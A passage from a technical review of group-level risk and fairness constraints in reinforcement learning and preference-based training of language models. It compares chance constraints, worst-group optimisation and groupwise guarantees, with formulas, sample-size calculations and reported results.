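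Eaton and colleagues propose to fix this by replacing the constraint h^g ≤ 0, where h^g is the shortfall of group g, with max(h^g, 0) ≤ 0. However, they apply the maximum to the mixture's average shortfall. As they note, this leaves the set of acceptable mixtures unchanged, so the three-policy mixture still satisfies the constraint.

Taking the maximum for each policy before averaging would prevent a surplus under one policy from offsetting a shortfall under another. But no fixed reward per step can represent that penalty, so the learner could not use a standard algorithm. Eaton and colleagues also suggest evaluating the individual policies and keeping the best. This avoids the mixture, but perhaps none of its policies satisfies every constraint.

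### From average rewards to violation probabilities

These constraints concern expected rewards. The reduction also works for violation probabilities in the clinic, as a short derivation shows, but it breaks down on the grid. Let V be 1 if a patient's trajectory violates the safety condition and 0 otherwise, and let x be the patient's attributes. For a group g, the constraint Pr(V = 1 | g) ≤ δ is equivalent to

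E[ (V − δ) g(x) ] ≤ 0

The left side is a sum over types of patient, so the regulator can search it as before. It multiplies each type's share of the population by the violation probability minus δ, then finds the group whose types have the highest total. The learner receives a penalty at the end of each failed trajectory, whose size depends on the patient's groups. Once the state includes a safety flag or one remaining budget, the learner's problem is an ordinary MDP, provided the policy can use the patient's attributes.

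Small groups still get weak protection. If the game ends with the left side at 0.001 instead of 0, the violation probability of a group with share p can exceed its limit by 0.001/p. That is 0.01 for a group with 10% of the population, 0.1 for a group with 1%, and 1 for a group with 0.1%, which therefore has no protection. Under the bound above, reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds.

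The regulator's search fails on the grid because a group's violation probability depends on which costs occur together. Suppose two districts each have a cost of 1 with probability 0.05, and the group containing both has a budget of 1. The group exceeds its budget with probability 0.05 if the two costs always occur together, and with probability 0 if they never do. Each district's average is the same in both cases, so the regulator would have to check every group against complete trajectories.

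The learner also has to track a budget for every group with nonzero weight. In FairFictRL, the learner responds to the average of all past choices, so ten groups may have nonzero weight after ten rounds. With 198 possible values per budget, ten budgets again have about 9 × 10²² combinations.

### Equal outcomes are a different requirement

Much research on groups limits the differences between them. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Group Fairness in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate policy for each group and require the expected returns of any two groups to differ by at most ε on every task. With 1,000 groups, each task has 499,500 pairs to compare, and one term in their bound on lost reward grows with the square of the number of groups. Group-level risk limits need only one constraint per group. They also cap the violation probability in each group, whereas an equality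 requirement would be met even if that probability were 60% in every group.

Song and colleagues tested their algorithm on a small simulated river with two groups and two closely related tasks. It kept the differences small on both tasks. An earlier algorithm, trained with a fairness constraint on the first task only, was about as fair on that task but clearly violated the limit on the second. Protecting a group from one kind of harm may therefore not protect it from another, even a similar one.

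### Worst-group training of language models

Language models are usually like the clinic, because each response goes to one user. In preference-based training, people compare pairs of responses, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If training minimises average error, the largest groups' preferences dominate.

A model can also meet a limit on average cost while many of its responses are unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes a model that met such a limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Very safe responses had offset the unsafe ones, which the paper calls "safety compensation". The paper contrasts this with a requirement that every response in the dataset be safe. A chance constraint lies between the two, and applying a separate one to each group also prevents safe responses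 to one group from offsetting unsafe responses to another.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. Each group has a weight αₖ. When the learner samples an example from group k with loss ℓ, it updates

αₖ ← αₖ exp(ηNℓ/Nₖ)

and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Here η is a step size, N is the number of examples and Nₖ is the number from group k. The factor N/Nₖ compensates small groups for appearing less often. With 1,000 equal groups it is 1,000, so a single example can change a group's weight dramatically unless the step size is tiny.

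Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using 309 to 712 examples per country. Over five training runs, the highest loss for any country was lower with their method than with standard training, and the differences between countries were smaller. They say that the method offers little advantage when groups are equally large and difficult, and that focusing on the worst group can reduce average performance.

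*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the same worst-group objective to reasoning problems. It groups the problems into non-overlapping levels of difficulty, so it does not test whether the objective protects groups of people.

Worst-group training minimises the largest violation probability across groups, without a risk limit. If two groups have violation probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02, the method keeps trying to reduce the larger one, even though both already satisfy a limit of 0.05. If no policy can bring the largest probability below 0.08, the method returns a policy that violates that limit. The minimum it finds is still useful to a designer who wants group constraints, because no common limit below it is feasible.

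### A separate benchmark for each group

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compare each group with the best result it could achieve on its own. Their algorithm, GLHF, keeps one probability distribution over the candidate responses for each group. For each user, GLHF uses a weighted mixture of the distributions for the user's groups, and one comparison from that user updates all of those distributions. This avoids training a separate model for each of up to 2ᴷ combinations of K groups.

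The permitted error shrinks roughly as √(log K/(Tpₖ)), where K is the number of groups, T is the number of users and pₖ is the group's share of the population. With four responses, 95% confidence and the limit on departures from the original model used in the paper's experiments, the formula requires about 20 million users for 6 groups and 40 million for 1,000 to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 for a group with 1% of users. Halving that group's share doubles the number of users required.

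The experiments were much smaller. In one, 3,369 people had rated four coffees, and Brodkey and colleagues selected six overlapping groups by attributes such as age and coffee expertise. They measured distortion, which is the average utility of a group's best fixed distribution divided by the utility the group actually received, so lower is better. In the other experiment, a language model rated six answers to a question while playing different personas. The table gives the average distortion of the worst-off group:

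| Method | Coffee ratings | Synthetic ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Standard population-wide method | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For the worst-off group of coffee drinkers, a random choice was better than learning from the whole population. These results are encouraging, but in the main setting Brodkey and colleagues assumed that users always choose the response they rate higher, a case in which the theory gives no useful bound. The advantage remained when the choices were noisy.

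One of their theorems also bounds violation probabilities. If an acceptable response has a utility of 1 and any other response has a utility of 0, a group's violation probability is at most F times that of its best fixed distribution, plus sampling error. F is about 1.08 if users choose an acceptable response over an unacceptable one 73% of the time, and about 2.3 if they do so 99% of the time. The bound is relative to what is achievable for the group, so it does not enforce a limit chosen by the designer.

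### Group constraints on reward models

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) uses Lagrange multipliers to impose explicit group constraints on the reward model, which scores responses during preference-based training. One version requires the reward model's average predicted probability of the human-preferred response to be similar across groups.

Choi and colleagues compare each group with one reference group instead of comparing every pair. With 1,000 groups, this reduces 499,500 comparisons to 999. However, two groups that are each within γ of the reference may differ from each other by as much as 2γ. Their guarantee also includes an error of order √(log(1/ζ)/n_min), where n_min is the size of the smallest group, so adding data from large groups does not reduce this error.

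They tested the method on three small language models with BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers. The table shows the bias score on ambiguous questions, where lower is better, for the original model and for the constraint described above:

| Model | Original | With constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.73 | 6.81 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.91 | 9.15 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.44 | 9.11 |

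Accuracy on these questions fell by 0.7 percentage points for Gemma and rose for the other two models. Choi and colleagues used the reward model to choose between answers in the benchmark tests. They did not train a language model with it, so the tests do not show whether the improvement would remain after reinforcement learning.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims to guarantee, with high probability, that a trained model satisfies a limit on harmfulness. That probability is a confidence level for the training procedure rather than a risk limit on the model's responses, although the guarantee can look like a chance constraint.

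### No direct test with many groups

No published study appears to have trained a policy under many group-level chance constraints. The closest theory is Lu and Yi's, which defines every violation probability over all trajectories from the same distribution of starting states, a definition that suits the grid.

A designer could adapt the definition to the clinic by setting the cost for group k to zero unless the patient belongs to that group. The limit on the probability over all patients would then be δ times the group's share. For a group with 1% of patients and δ = 0.05, the limit would be 0.0005. A margin of 0.01 within the group would become 0.0001 overall, and with 1,000 constraints the validation rule would require about 2.1 billion trajectories. Testing the group on its own trajectories would require 212,000 of them, which would take about 21 million patients to collect if patients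 arrive at random.
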